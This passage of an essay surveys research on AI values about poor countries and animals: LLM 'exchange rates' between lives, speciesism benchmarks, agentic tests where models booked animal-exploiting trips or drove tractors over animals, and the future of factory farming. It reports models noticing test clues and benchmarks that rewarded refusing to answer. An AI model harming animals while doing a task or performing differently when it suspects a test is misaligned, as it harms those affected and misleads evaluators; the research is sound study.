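where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Outcomes with equal scores each get chosen half the time, and a large gap makes the choice almost certain. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is a number of lives, and calculated how many lives in one country scored the same as a given number in another.

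Results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it valued one Japanese life at roughly 10 American lives and one Nigerian life at about 20. They also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and Chinese lives above American ones. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* revisits these results. Taken at face value, these priorities would favor the farmer in Malawi.

These exchange rates can make a slight preference look large. If two countries' curves have the same *a* and their *b* values differ by *d*, the exchange rate is e^(*d*/*a*). With *d* = 0.23, it is about 1.26 if *a* is 1, but about 10 if *a* is 0.1. A model whose answers hardly depend on how many lives are at stake has a low *a*, so it can seem to value people very unequally.

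The result also depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the country comparisons with GPT-4o and found unequal preferences when the model had to favour one side. When it could answer "No preference", it always did. Another critic suspected that models were treating the options as two pieces of news rather than as a decision, and found much weaker preferences after rewording the question. One of the original researchers later reported that the exchange rates move much closer to one-to-one if models can reason before they answer.

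In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put such choices inside ordinary tasks, like writing a news article or a Reddit post. Across five models, the typical exchange rate between outcomes shifted by a factor of about 2.5 depending on the task. The task also changed how much each model favoured rich or poor countries when ranking them on things like culture and beauty.

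Even a consistent preference may not affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found that seven newer models also ranked countries consistently. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Sometimes the outcome was saving lives in a country the model had ranked high, and sometimes in one it had ranked low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers instead told the models how important it was to do well, judges preferred that work 77 percent of the time. These results give little reason to think that models' own leanings will decide who gets help, and their principals' wishes probably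 matter much more.

### When a little goodwill is enough

*Convergence and Compromise*, published by the research organisation Forethought, takes seriously the argument that wealth makes people more generous. If selfish spending becomes less and less satisfying, and people care even slightly about others, the very rich should eventually spend most of their money on others. The paper warns that some selfish desires may have no limit. For example, someone might want twice as many galaxies, or a grander monument than their rival's.

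Forethought is pessimistic about whether people will agree on what the best possible future looks like. That matters less for poverty and disease. People with very different moral views would make curing diseases and ending extreme poverty high priorities, and their serious disagreements would be about lower priorities. A future that is far from ideal by Forethought's standards could therefore still be free of malaria.

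People who disagree can also make deals. *Moral trade*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives the example of Greg, who cares more about animals, and Paul, who cares more about poverty. If Greg starts giving to the poor in return for Paul giving up meat, both will think the world has improved. A small group that cares strongly about the farmer could likewise pay a much larger group that doesn't mind either way. Superintelligent AIs could find such deals and make sure both sides keep them.

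Taxes can achieve something similar. Suppose each of a million people values a dollar of their own a thousand times as much as a dollar for the distant poor. None of them will give anything alone. But a tax of one dollar each would send the poor a million dollars, which each taxpayer values as much as $1,000 of their own, so they should all vote for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calls things many people value in this way "moral public goods", and gives ending factory farming as another possible example.

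Without a tax, each person would prefer to let others pay to help the poor. Forethought at first hoped that superintelligence would let people solve this problem with voluntary contracts, but found the problem surprisingly hard to avoid. People could even alter their own minds to stop caring about the poor, and would then have no reason to contribute.

### When it isn't

Slight goodwill achieves much less when one person has all the power. In Forethought's example, a person gets √*x* of satisfaction from *x* dollars of ordinary comforts, 0.025*y* from *y* dollars of private projects, and 0.000000000005*g* from *g* dollars that anyone spends on a moral public good. A ruler who owns 100 trillion dollars spends 400 on comforts, because any further dollar of comforts adds less than the 0.025 gained from a dollar of private projects. The ruler spends the rest on private projects and nothing on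 the public good, where a dollar adds only 0.000000000005.

If 10 billion people share the money equally but don't coordinate, the public good still gets nothing. If they agree that everyone will match each contribution, each dollar one person gives puts 10 billion dollars into the public good. This is worth 0.05 to that person, twice as much as a dollar spent on private projects. Together they end up spending 99 trillion dollars on the public good.

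These numbers are invented, and Forethought admits that the result depends on people's preferences. If people give a fixed share of their money regardless of how much good it does, coordination won't make them give more. With some other preferences, spreading power more widely would reduce spending on shared goals. But the farmer would have a simpler reason to want power spread widely. If she were one of the 10 billion, she would have 10,000 dollars and could buy the drug herself.

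A ruler whose selfish desires were fully satisfied might still cure her, because it would take almost no resources. But the outcome would then depend on one person's character, and nobody could remove a ruler who turned out to be cruel. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, seize power illegitimately, but a government that builds its own AI can leave that rule out.

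The people in charge may also give no weight to strangers, in which case they won't help them however cheap it becomes. It may be more common that they would care about the farmer if they thought about her, but never think about her. A superintelligent adviser could bring her to their attention, but Forethought doubts that most people want to find out what they ought to care about. People may choose AIs that already share their outlook, as politicians tend to do with advisers.

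The hardest cases are those where helping someone defeats the principal's purpose. A government at war may want the enemy's population to go hungry, and cheaper food only makes its blockade more important. A mining company that wants the farmer's land won't want an AI that helps her keep it. Bargaining is also risky here, because a person who cares about others can be blackmailed. In Forethought's example, someone who doesn't care about animals threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless a person who does care pays.

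People who suffered discrimination have often won better treatment by protesting, striking and building movements. The farmer could join such a movement, though a strike does little good once machines do the work. Chickens and people who haven't been born can't protest or strike, so they will get only what others ask for on their behalf.

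## Do language models discount the interests of animals?

Today's language models rarely give weight to animals' interests unprompted. They usually recognise when people discount an animal's interests, but they seldom object. When they act for a user, most ignore animals' interests unless someone has told them not to.

### Where a model could pick it up

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Someone who objects to boiling a dog alive but not a lobster is speciesist if their only reason is that one is a dog. If their reason is that they believe lobsters feel less pain, they aren't speciesist, even if that belief is mistaken.

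A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. In that text, "chicken" appears in recipes far more often than in accounts of a bird's life, and a model that predicts recipes well has learned to treat chickens as food. The style of the text may matter too. *Assert, don't describe* advises people whose writing may end up in training data to state a moral position outright rather than describe a scene neutrally. If that is right, an investigator's careful account of a broiler shed may influence a model less than an editorial condemning the shed.

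Companies then pay people to compare a model's answers, and train it towards the ones those people prefer. A rater who asked for a chicken recipe will probably prefer an answer without a paragraph on how the bird lived. Companies also write rules for their models. If a rule forbids harm to third parties and nobody has specified whether a hen counts as a third party, the model has to rely on what it learned from text and raters.

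In 2022, Thilo Hagendorff, Leonie Bossert, Yip Fai Tse and the philosopher Peter Singer published the first study of speciesism in AI. They found it in both image-recognition systems and language models, and attributed it to the training data.

### Recognising speciesism without condemning it

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test so far. The test used 1,003 statements that the researchers considered speciesist, such as a remark by someone pleased with their new buffalo-hide boots. A Claude model wrote the statements and the researchers checked them. More than half were about meat, and none were about cats or dogs. Seventeen models from six companies had to classify each statement as speciesist or not, and as morally wrong or acceptable.

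On average, the models judged only 34 percent of the statements to be wrong, though they called 86 percent speciesist. They condemned statements about meat 28 percent of the time, leather 30 percent, hunting 38 percent and fur 49 percent. This roughly matches Western custom, in which fur is controversial and meat is not. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B condemned the most statements, just over half. More capable models did not condemn more. For example, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet condemned 30, 19 and 21 percent.

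The gap between 86 and 34 percent doesn't mean the models contradict themselves. A person can know that vegans call leather boots speciesist and still see nothing wrong with them. The study didn't test people on these statements, so nobody knows whether 34 percent is higher or lower than an ordinary person's score.

Comparisons of seven models with people gave conflicting results. On a questionnaire where 7 is the most speciesist score, Americans averaged about 3.6 and the models between 1.8 and 3.3, though the models had probably seen the questionnaire in their training data. When only one of two sinking boats could be saved, the models nearly always chose to save one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. They did so more consistently than adults, and far more than children aged five to nine.

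A third test involved a human and a chimpanzee who both needed the only dose of a medicine. When the researchers described the two as equally intelligent, people favoured the human, but no model favoured either. When the chimpanzee was the more intelligent, five of the seven models favoured the chimpanzee. The models' choices may therefore depend on intelligence rather than species, although the researchers caution that mentioning intelligence may have made the models treat it as important.

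Nearly all the models also favoured a more intelligent human over a less intelligent one, much more strongly than people did. A superintelligence with the same priorities might neglect people with severe intellectual disabilities, and it might conclude that its own interests matter more than anyone else's.

The clearest evidence of speciesism comes from a smaller test in which four older models were asked to continue a sentence about killing, processing or eating an animal. They complied 59 percent of the time for pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95 percent of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. This gap is hard to explain by capacity to suffer, since few biologists would say that a pig suffers much less than a dog.

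### Scoring what models say

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. The first version of AnimalHarmBench, from 2025, measured how far a model's answers risked harm to animals. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* describes a flaw in that version, which penalised answers that might help someone break the law, even to rescue an animal, but treated intensive farming as neutral because it is legal. A model could do well by refusing to answer.

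The second version, now called ANIMA, began with 26 questions, such as whether bivalves have feelings. Another AI grades each answer on up to 13 criteria, including attention to the animal's interests and acknowledgement of uncertainty. GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 out of 1, Grok-4-fast 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.65. These differences are hard to interpret because a reviewer found that even extremely biased models would score between about 0.56 and 0.84.

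Some of the marking is also debatable. When asked whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar, Claude Haiku chose the boar because farmers can breed more pigs but an ecosystem can't easily replace a boar. The marker counted this as prejudice. A reader objected that species is often a reasonable guide to things that matter morally, as when someone saves an octopus rather than a shrimp.

A model that gives a good answer may drop it when the user argues. *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 1,088 conversations per model. The user first asks an everyday question, such as which anti-bark collar to buy, and then asks directly about the animal's welfare. The user then pushes back in three more messages, for example by saying that most people don't worry about this or that better standards would ruin farmers. An AI judge scores from 0 to 1 how well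 the model keeps to its position.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.76, GPT-5.5 scored 0.66 and DeepSeek V4 scored 0.51. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored lowest of the seven models, at 0.31. Claude's lead may be partly due to how the test was run, since a Claude model wrote the scenarios and a different judge marked Claude's answers. When three experts rated 40 of Claude's conversations, they agreed poorly with one another and gave scores 0.27 lower on average than the AI judge did.

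Models defended pets most firmly (0.60), followed by wild animals (0.52), farmed animals (0.46) and invertebrates (0.40). But the conversations about pets were mostly different from those about shrimp. When Luong and colleagues changed only the animal in a conversation, scores differed by an average of just 0.027. Much of the apparent ranking may therefore come from the situations in which people discuss each kind of animal.

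### Do models act as they answer?

One ANIMA question asks whether a tourist in Thailand should choose an elephant trek or an elephant sanctuary. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's *Stated values, revealed habits* points out that the question gives away the expected answer, because hardly anyone except animal advocates compares the two. It reports that models that condemned the trek in their answers booked one when acting as travel agents.

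The booking test comes from *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026). A user asks for something like an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville and doesn't mention animals. The model searches a list of six to eight options, at least one of which exploits animals, and buys tickets. The test has 13 such scenarios, with variations in price, rating and order. Choosing at random would avoid the harmful options 65 percent of the time.

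None of the ten models beat chance. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest, at 64.7 percent, while GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 each scored 19 percent. Chance is a hard baseline to beat here because a harmful option was deliberately made the closest match to each request. An agent that cared only about matching the request would always choose the harmful option, such as a bullfight, and score close to zero. Even GPT-5.5 sometimes did better than such an agent would, though price or ratings may explain some of the difference. Nobody has yet given the same requests to human travel agents.

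The models almost always booked camel rides in Morocco and a marine park in Orlando, but mostly avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii. They tended to avoid an activity more when a larger share of the writing about it concerns animal welfare. This is consistent with models learning their views from text, though 13 scenarios are too few to be sure.

In a second round, the researchers told each model that it worked for a company that favours trips that are good for "the people, animals, and places" they touch. The instruction didn't specify which bookings to avoid. Scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, and Opus 4.8 reached 94 percent.

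In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models each directed two tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it or use extra fuel to swerve. The models were good at avoiding rocks, so the deaths weren't accidents. The share of animals killed ranged from 0.4 to 98.8 percent, and more capable models did not consistently kill fewer.

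Instructions again had a large effect. With a briefing that included a moral instruction, five of the six reasoning models killed fewer than 6 percent of the animals. Without it, all six killed more than 84 percent. A short block of operating instructions could override the moral one. Every model killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, possibly because farmed animals belong to somebody. This is the opposite of the ranking in the conversations.

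### Training a model to care

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a small research group, helped create most of these tests and also works on a remedy. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) describe the group's main experiment. They used an AI to write roughly 3,000 documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents claimed that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on these documents and, for comparison, another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

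The copy trained on documents scored 77 percent on ANIMA, and the other scored 40 percent. The gap overstates the advantage of documents, because they contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the other copy's training data. The group also developed ANIMA alongside the training method, so the test may favor that method.

The effect didn't last. After 2,500 examples of ordinary training that had nothing to do with animals, the scores were 48 and 42 percent. After 5,000 they were 52.2 and 51.7, too close to tell apart. Commercial models go through far more training. CaML had been more optimistic in *Compassion in Machine Learning*, an appeal for funding, than in its paper, reporting large improvements that persist through ordinary further training. Other researchers have found that documents about well-behaved AI can have lasting effects. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order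 of training matters, because they started with a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

Training examples that include reasoning may increase a model's concern for animals more than bare answers do. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that a model showed more concern for animals when its training examples explained that concern. The model still answered programming questions normally, without mentioning animals.

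CaML also worries that an AI which learns to disregard animals might conclude that it can disregard any powerless being, eventually including humans. There is a little evidence that concern for animals, at least, carries over to people. The model trained on documents about animals also scored higher on a 15-question test of compassion towards people than one trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after further training.

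### What the companies' rules say

The group has made contacts at leading AI companies, but has not shown that any of them has adopted its methods. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) already includes the "welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" in an unordered list of values that Claude should weigh against one another, alongside others such as people's autonomy, the rule of law and the benefits of innovation. The constitution treats harm to non-human beings as a reason against an action, but none of its absolute prohibitions protects animals, so Claude would have to use its judgement if, for example, a poultry company asked for help to make chicken cheaper.

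OpenAI and Google give animals less prominence. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, which leaves open whether animals matter. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app rule out output depicting gratuitous violence against animals, which protects users from unpleasant content but doesn't help farmed animals. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for AI developers lists risks to non-human welfare but doesn't require any particular test for them.

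There is little evidence that Anthropic's rule explains Claude's good results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another Anthropic model, avoided harmful bookings no more than 40 percent of the time. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

### Should an AI hold views its users reject?

Most people eat meat, and many would resent an assistant that disapproved. In the comments on *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?*, a forum post about the booking test, one person argued that an AI should treat animals as important rather than ignore them. Someone replied that word processors don't refuse to edit a text because somebody might use it to oppress people, and that even guns don't decide whether to fire.

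The comparison with word processors is convincing when a user asks for a bullfight by name, but less so when the user asks for an exciting evening and leaves the choice to the AI. Unlike a word processor, the AI then has to choose between a bullfight and a flamenco show, as a travel agent would. Ignoring the bull when making that choice also reflects a view about how much the bull matters.

A stronger objection is that one model talks to an enormous number of people, so promoting its own views could make their opinions more alike. Anthropic tells Claude to be wary of this. The methods that make a model kinder to animals would also let a company or government give it values that animal advocates would hate. Jotautaitė and colleagues reply that a model also influences society when it repeats prevailing attitudes, because it makes them harder to change.

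It is also unclear what most users reject. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how people's moral concern expands, 49 percent of American adults said they supported a ban on factory farming. Most of those supporters almost certainly ate meat. An AI that followed their stated values would therefore make different choices, such as which eggs to buy, than one that imitated their purchases.

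Even people who want models to care about animals don't usually want constant lectures. Luong and colleagues think a model should raise animal welfare when a company asks about its suppliers, but not when someone asks how to season chicken soup. One of the ANIMA criteria rewards suggesting a less harmful option when it costs little more. If caged eggs cost $3 and free-range eggs cost $3.20, an AI shopping for someone could mention the difference once and then buy whichever the user wanted. This would respect users' choices but do little for animals whose better treatment is expensive.

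### What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?

If people did want an AI to serve animals, it would have to infer their preferences from their behavior, since animals can't give instructions. Hens, for example, will push through heavy doors to reach a nest before they lay, so an AI could work out how much they want one. But animals, like people, sometimes want what harms them. Farmers restrict how much the parents of broiler chickens eat, because breeders have given these birds such large appetites that eating freely damages their health. An AI that followed the birds' preferences would harm them by letting them eat as much as they wanted.

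An AI that aimed at welfare would try to give the birds good lives, and would probably breed birds with smaller appetites. It might accept farming if the animals lived well and died without pain. It might also change the animals instead of improving conditions on the farm. The philosopher Paul Thompson has discussed hens that are blind from birth and seem to suffer less in crowded sheds. If so, breeding only blind hens would improve welfare, though most people find the idea repellent.

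On a rights view, such as the one Tom Regan defended in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), it is wrong to treat animals as resources at all. An AI aligned to this view would refuse to design even the most humane chicken farm. It might also leave wild animals alone where an AI aligned to animal welfare would try to relieve their suffering.

The existing tests also measure different things. Jotautaitė and colleagues count praise for a leather jacket as speciesist regardless of how the animal lived, which is close to a rights view. The booking test counts well-run sanctuaries as acceptable, and the tractor test counts only deaths. A model could consistently hold one view and do well on one test but badly on another, so "more animal-friendly" doesn't mean the same thing across these results.

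### What this says about superintelligence

The newsletter argues that a more capable model is better at guessing what an examiner wants, so its answers to moral questions are weaker evidence of what it will do. Models that scored higher on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, also tended to score higher on AnimalHarmBench. Only six models had scores on both, which is a very small sample, but there is no obvious reason why skill at puzzles should make a model kinder. One of the benchmark's makers confirmed that models can score almost 100 percent if they see the marking criteria.

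Tests of behaviour are harder for models to recognise, but not impossible. An AI judge found no sign in 3,120 transcripts that models knew the bookings were a test. But in an earlier version of the test, one model noticed that its search results were out of date, and the AI judge missed this. A superintelligence would probably notice far more such clues.

The results are better evidence on whether intelligence by itself will bring concern for animals. Models already recognise speciesism, and the more capable ones have not been consistently more willing to condemn it or to swerve. A superintelligence might reflect much more deeply than any current model and reach a different conclusion, but it would act on that conclusion only if someone had built it to follow its own moral judgment rather than its principals' wishes.

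A few sentences of instructions from whoever deploys a current model can greatly change how it treats animals. If superintelligence is as obedient, a poultry company's AI will give hens' interests roughly as much weight as the company tells it to. Developers could try to instil a concern for animals that no customer can switch off, but the more firmly they fixed it, the harder it would be to correct if they had misjudged what animals need.

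## Would factory farming and the suffering of wild animals end?

So far, technology has made people richer and the lives of farm animals worse. The world produces about five times as much meat as in 1961, for a population less than three times as large. Antibiotics, cheap grain and selective breeding helped feed billions of people, but they also let farmers keep tens of thousands of chickens in one shed. In 1925, American chickens took 112 days to reach 2.5 pounds. They now reach 6.5 pounds in about 47 days, and many grow too heavy for their legs.

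People tend to eat more meat as they get richer. China's meat supply was under 5 kilograms per person in 1961 and is now over 60, about half the American figure. Income isn't the only factor, since Indians eat far less meat than people in many countries that are just as poor. Consumption levels off in rich countries, and in Germany it fell by about an eighth between 2018 and 2024. But the number of animals can rise even when the weight of meat doesn't. It takes well over a hundred chickens to produce as much meat as one cow, so people who switch from beef to chicken put many more animals on factory farms.

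Many of these buyers say they dislike factory farming. In a Sentience Institute survey, 49 percent of American adults supported banning it, and 75 percent said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals. The institute estimates that about 99 percent of American farm animals live on factory farms, so most of those people must be mistaken about what they buy. *AI and Cultivated Meat* (Moulange and McAuliffe, 2026) cites a study in which 59 percent of the meals people picked in a hypothetical choice were meat-free, compared with 36 percent of actual sales.

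Votes on factory farming have had mixed results. In 2022, 63 percent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end it. But in 2018, 63 percent of Californian voters voted to ban the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small cages and crates, although this was likely to raise prices. Most people seem to want cheap meat but would rather that animals didn't suffer for it, and a superintelligence might let them have both.

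### Growing meat from cells

Cultivated meat is real meat that companies grow without raising and killing an animal. They take a few cells, find a line that keeps dividing, and feed it a nutrient liquid in a steel tank. In 2021 the engineer David Humbird estimated that producing the meat at large scale would cost about $37 a kilogram, many times the wholesale price of chicken.

The liquid is usually the largest running cost, and companies say they have made it much cheaper. Moulange and McAuliffe, who work at Rethink Priorities, found claims of 22 pence a litre from one company and 7 cents from another. These companies want to impress investors. The price per litre can also mislead. If a kilogram of meat needs 40 litres of a 10-cent liquid, the liquid costs 4 dollars, but if 10 litres of a 30-cent liquid were enough, it would cost 3 dollars.

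The tanks are a bigger problem. By one estimate, growing 0.3 percent of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the drug industry's bioreactor capacity. At the same productivity, growing all the world's meat would take roughly 3,700 to 15,000 times that capacity. If robots started with as much capacity as the drug industry has and doubled it every year, they would need 12 to 14 years to reach that level. Better cells could shorten that time, and tanks are getting cheaper. One company tested a 320-litre tank that cost 12,500 pounds, while similar tanks can cost 250,000 pounds.

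Annual investment in cultivated meat fell from about 1 billion dollars in 2021 to 74 million in 2025. Believer Meats won American approval and built a factory that could make 12,000 tonnes a year, but filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after allegedly failing to pay its builders.

Current AI could help to choose nutrients and spot failing batches, but companies keep the data it would need secret. A superintelligence could get such data by running its own experiments. Moulange and McAuliffe look only about five years ahead and assume that nobody builds AGI by then, so we can infer little about superintelligence from their doubts about the science. The political problems they raise are harder to dismiss. They found no obvious way for AI to reverse bans or win over hostile consumers, since meat companies can use the same AI for their own campaigns.

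Eight American states, with about a fifth of the country's population, have banned the sale of cultivated meat, as have Italy and Hungary. A federal appeals court recently upheld Florida's ban, according to Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026). In the European Union, four or more countries with over 35 percent of the population can block a new food. France, Italy and Austria, which have about 30 percent, raised concerns about cultivated meat in a joint note in 2024. With Hungary and Romania, they would have enough votes to block it. Some defenders doubt that any present law would survive superintelligence, but a ban could still delay cultivated meat until superintelligence arrives.

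### If both kinds of meat are cheap

*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* argues that people might still prefer meat from animals even if the science of cultivated meat works and the bans on it are lifted. AI that made cultivated meat cheap would make farmed meat cheap too, because robots would also build and run factory farms. The cost of both would then depend mostly on the price of crops such as corn and soy. A millionaire who could buy a year's supply of farmed meat for $10 or cultivated meat for $10.25 would buy whichever they liked more.

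Cultured cells have one advantage over animals because they don't use food to grow bones or walk around. This matters a lot for beef but much less for shrimp, which need under two kilograms of feed for each kilogram they gain.

The post gives an 80 percent chance that somebody develops cultivated meat and, if that happens, a 40 percent chance that most meat will come from cells or some other method that involves no living beings. Multiplying these gives a 32 percent chance that AI makes factory farms obsolete. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had put the second chance at 70 percent, which gives 56 percent overall, so the disagreement is almost entirely about what people will want to eat.

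Among Americans who said they were unlikely to try cultivated meat, 37 percent said they preferred ordinary meat and 36 percent thought it wasn't natural. But people may change their minds once they taste it. In a 2020 experiment, people who ate two ordinary burgers gave a higher score to the one researchers had told them was cultivated. Religious rules could also matter. *TAI-driven clean meat won’t solve the problem*, a post about transformative AI, notes that up to 2 billion people might refuse meat that isn't halal. But in May 2025, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy approved cultivated meat under certain conditions.

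*Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* makes a good case for optimism about factory farming. It would be surprising if the best possible meat needed a brain, since brains use energy and an animal's ability to suffer isn't why people eat it. People who are sentimental about traditional farming would presumably want cows in a meadow rather than pigs in a crate. According to the post, there is still some risk that a government bans new kinds of food early on and the ban becomes permanent.

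New technology has sometimes reduced the use of animals and sometimes increased it. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, because cars and tractors did their work better. Farmers made the switch without being persuaded that horses had rights. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps in the nineteenth century, but whalers found new buyers, such as makers of soap and margarine, and used steamships and explosive harpoons to catch far more whales. They killed nearly 3 million in the twentieth century. Farm animals also have other uses, including leather, pet food and medical research, so a perfect replacement for meat might not end every factory farm.

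In the *AGI & Animals Symposium*, an online discussion in March 2026, the researcher Lee Wall gave a probability of over 85 percent that factory farming will be gone a hundred years after AGI. That forecast allows for it to continue for decades first. At today's rate, more than 800 billion land animals would be slaughtered in ten years.

### Kinder farms

Farms could also treat animals better without any new kind of meat. Suppose a family spends 400 dollars a year on chicken, and birds that grow more slowly and have more room cost 40 percent more. The extra 160 dollars is about 0.27 percent of an income of 60,000 dollars, and would be under 0.03 percent if that income rose tenfold. A government could require better conditions, and few voters would notice an extra cost that small.

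But farms already leave out improvements that cost very little. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) pointed out that the meat industry quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanical slaughter, which save money, but largely ignored technologies that mainly help animals. One of these lets hatcheries determine a chick's sex in the egg, so they don't have to kill the males after hatching. Many German and French hatcheries adopted it after their governments restricted the killing of male chicks. Even in a very rich society, a farm that pays for something its customers can't see will lose sales to one that doesn't, unless the law makes both pay.

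*Precision livestock farming* uses sensors and AI to manage animals. Cameras can detect that a pig is limping, and microphones can pick up coughing before a worker would. This could greatly reduce suffering from disease, but disease also limits how many animals a farmer can keep together. Suppose a shed can hold 20,000 chickens before infections become too costly. If AI detects infections early, the same shed might hold 30,000 with no higher death rate, and each bird would have a third less space.

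Sam Tucker Davis, who opposes this kind of farming, notes that antibiotics had the same effect by letting farmers crowd animals together. He cites 26-storey pig farms in China that use AI, and automated containers of black soldier flies, which replace soy in chicken feed. If flies can suffer, a fly farm might add far more suffering animals than the number of chickens it feeds.

### Animals that can't suffer

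Breeders might also produce animals that feel nothing. In 2009 the philosopher Adam Shriver proposed altering livestock so that pain no longer bothered them but they kept the reflexes that protect them from injury. A superintelligence might go further and grow a chicken's body with only the parts of the brain that control breathing and heartbeat. This would avoid some of the difficulty of growing a whole steak or chicken breast from loose cells.

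An attempt to create chickens that can't suffer could fail without anyone noticing. Chickens can't report how they feel, and a bird that no longer flinches or cries out may still be in pain. Farmers would have reason to accept weak evidence that it wasn't. A superintelligence might eventually understand consciousness well enough to check, but its principals would have to want an honest answer. Shoppers who find cultivated meat unnatural may object even more to brainless chickens.

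### Would people come to care more?

Erich Grunewald argued in Tremlett's *AGI & Animals* (2026), a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people have come to care more about animals over time, but that technology has made cruel farming cheaper at an even faster rate. He expects the balance to change because farmed meat is already cheap, tasty and convenient, so it has less room to improve than the alternatives do.

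People may also find it easier to condemn factory farming once they no longer depend on it. In 2010 Steve Loughnan and colleagues gave some volunteers dried beef and others nuts, and those who had eaten the beef then said that cows deserved less moral concern. If eating animals makes people care less about them, cheap cultivated meat could change people's morals as well as their diet. The effect was small and found in a laboratory, though, and many vegetarians in India didn't need a substitute for meat.

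Factory farming is more likely than not to end in the long run if people stay in control and can still change their laws, because good substitutes would exist, society would be very wealthy, and dislike of cruelty is fairly widespread. It is much less likely to end quickly by default. AI helps least with obstacles such as bans on new foods and distrust of them, but campaigners can work on these now.

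### Animals in the wild

Wild animals may matter more in total than farmed ones because there are so many more of them. If ants can feel, and each matters even a millionth as much as a chicken, the world's estimated 20 quadrillion ants would matter as much as 20 billion chickens. That isn't far below the number of chickens alive at any moment.

Many wild animals also die very young. If a frog lays 10,000 eggs in her lifetime and the number of frogs stays the same, only about two of her young will live to breed, and the rest will die first. Many will die as eggs, which probably feel nothing, but others will starve or be eaten. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued from a model of evolution that nature probably contains more suffering than enjoyment. In 2019 he and Zach Groff found an error in the model and concluded that the corrected version left the question open.

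A few campaigns have already spared wild animals terrible deaths. Since the late 1970s, European governments have scattered bait containing rabies vaccine, and they have almost eliminated the disease among foxes in much of the continent. American officials drove out the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, by releasing huge numbers of sterile males. Both campaigns were meant to protect people or livestock, and it is hard to know whether they reduced suffering overall, because a fox that doesn't die of rabies may starve instead.

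A superintelligence could do better if it could predict such side effects. Alistair Stewart, who works at the Center for Reducing Suffering, suggested in the symposium that people could tell it to stop hyenas from eating baby gazelles alive while keeping the beauty of nature. If it just removed the hyenas, the gazelles would multiply until they ran out of grass. It might instead have to give the gazelles contraceptives, treat their diseases and feed the hyenas meat grown from cells, and do something similar for millions of other species.

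It is unclear who would ask for this. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, cites surveys that find some support for helping wild animals in narrow ways, but he doubts that people would accept large-scale intervention for the animals' own sake. Conservationists mostly try to protect species and ecosystems, which aren't threatened by the death of one gazelle. Someone who loves the Serengeti because people haven't reshaped it would see Stewart's plan as destroying it. An AI aligned to that person's values would protect the hyenas' way of life, including their killing of gazelles.

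A superintelligence that gave people everything they wanted could also make things much better or much worse for wild animals by accident. If a much larger economy covers forests with buildings and solar panels, fewer wild animals will be born. That would be good for animals if most of their lives are miserable and bad if most are worth living.

### Wildlife on other planets

The worst outcome raised in this debate is that people use superintelligence to settle other planets and take wildlife with them. They might want forests for their beauty, or plants and insects to keep the air breathable. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?* favours spreading nature parks through the universe, but warns that people might make exact copies of Earth's ecosystems because that is the obvious thing to do. It suggests designing the parks so that their animals are peaceful herbivores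 or can't suffer.

Jo, an animal welfare worker who took part in the symposium, thinks that AI would be good for animals in most futures but bad for them on average, because the bad futures are much larger. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 99 percent chance that superintelligence ends all wild animal suffering, and a 1 percent chance that settlers copy Earth's wildlife onto 1,000 planets. The average outcome is then ten times as much suffering as on Earth today. But if the chance of copying is one in 10,000, the average is a tenth of today's suffering. Nobody can tell which of these chances is closer to the truth.

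Eckerström Liedholm similarly points out that the number of animals on Earth can't fall below zero, while there is no comparable limit on how many animals people could create elsewhere, including simulated animals if they can feel. This imbalance most worries people who think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.

Settlers probably wouldn't take wildlife or farm animals to other planets. Wildlife would be slow and expensive to establish on a dead planet, and a civilisation that could do it could probably make air and food more easily with machines. Keeping herds of cows on a starship would also use energy that the crew needed to save. Aidan Kankyoku, an animal advocate, still thinks people are more likely to take factory farms to other planets than nature. Jo considers both optimistic and pessimistic guesses about such a distant future too unreliable to act on.

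### The debate of March 2026

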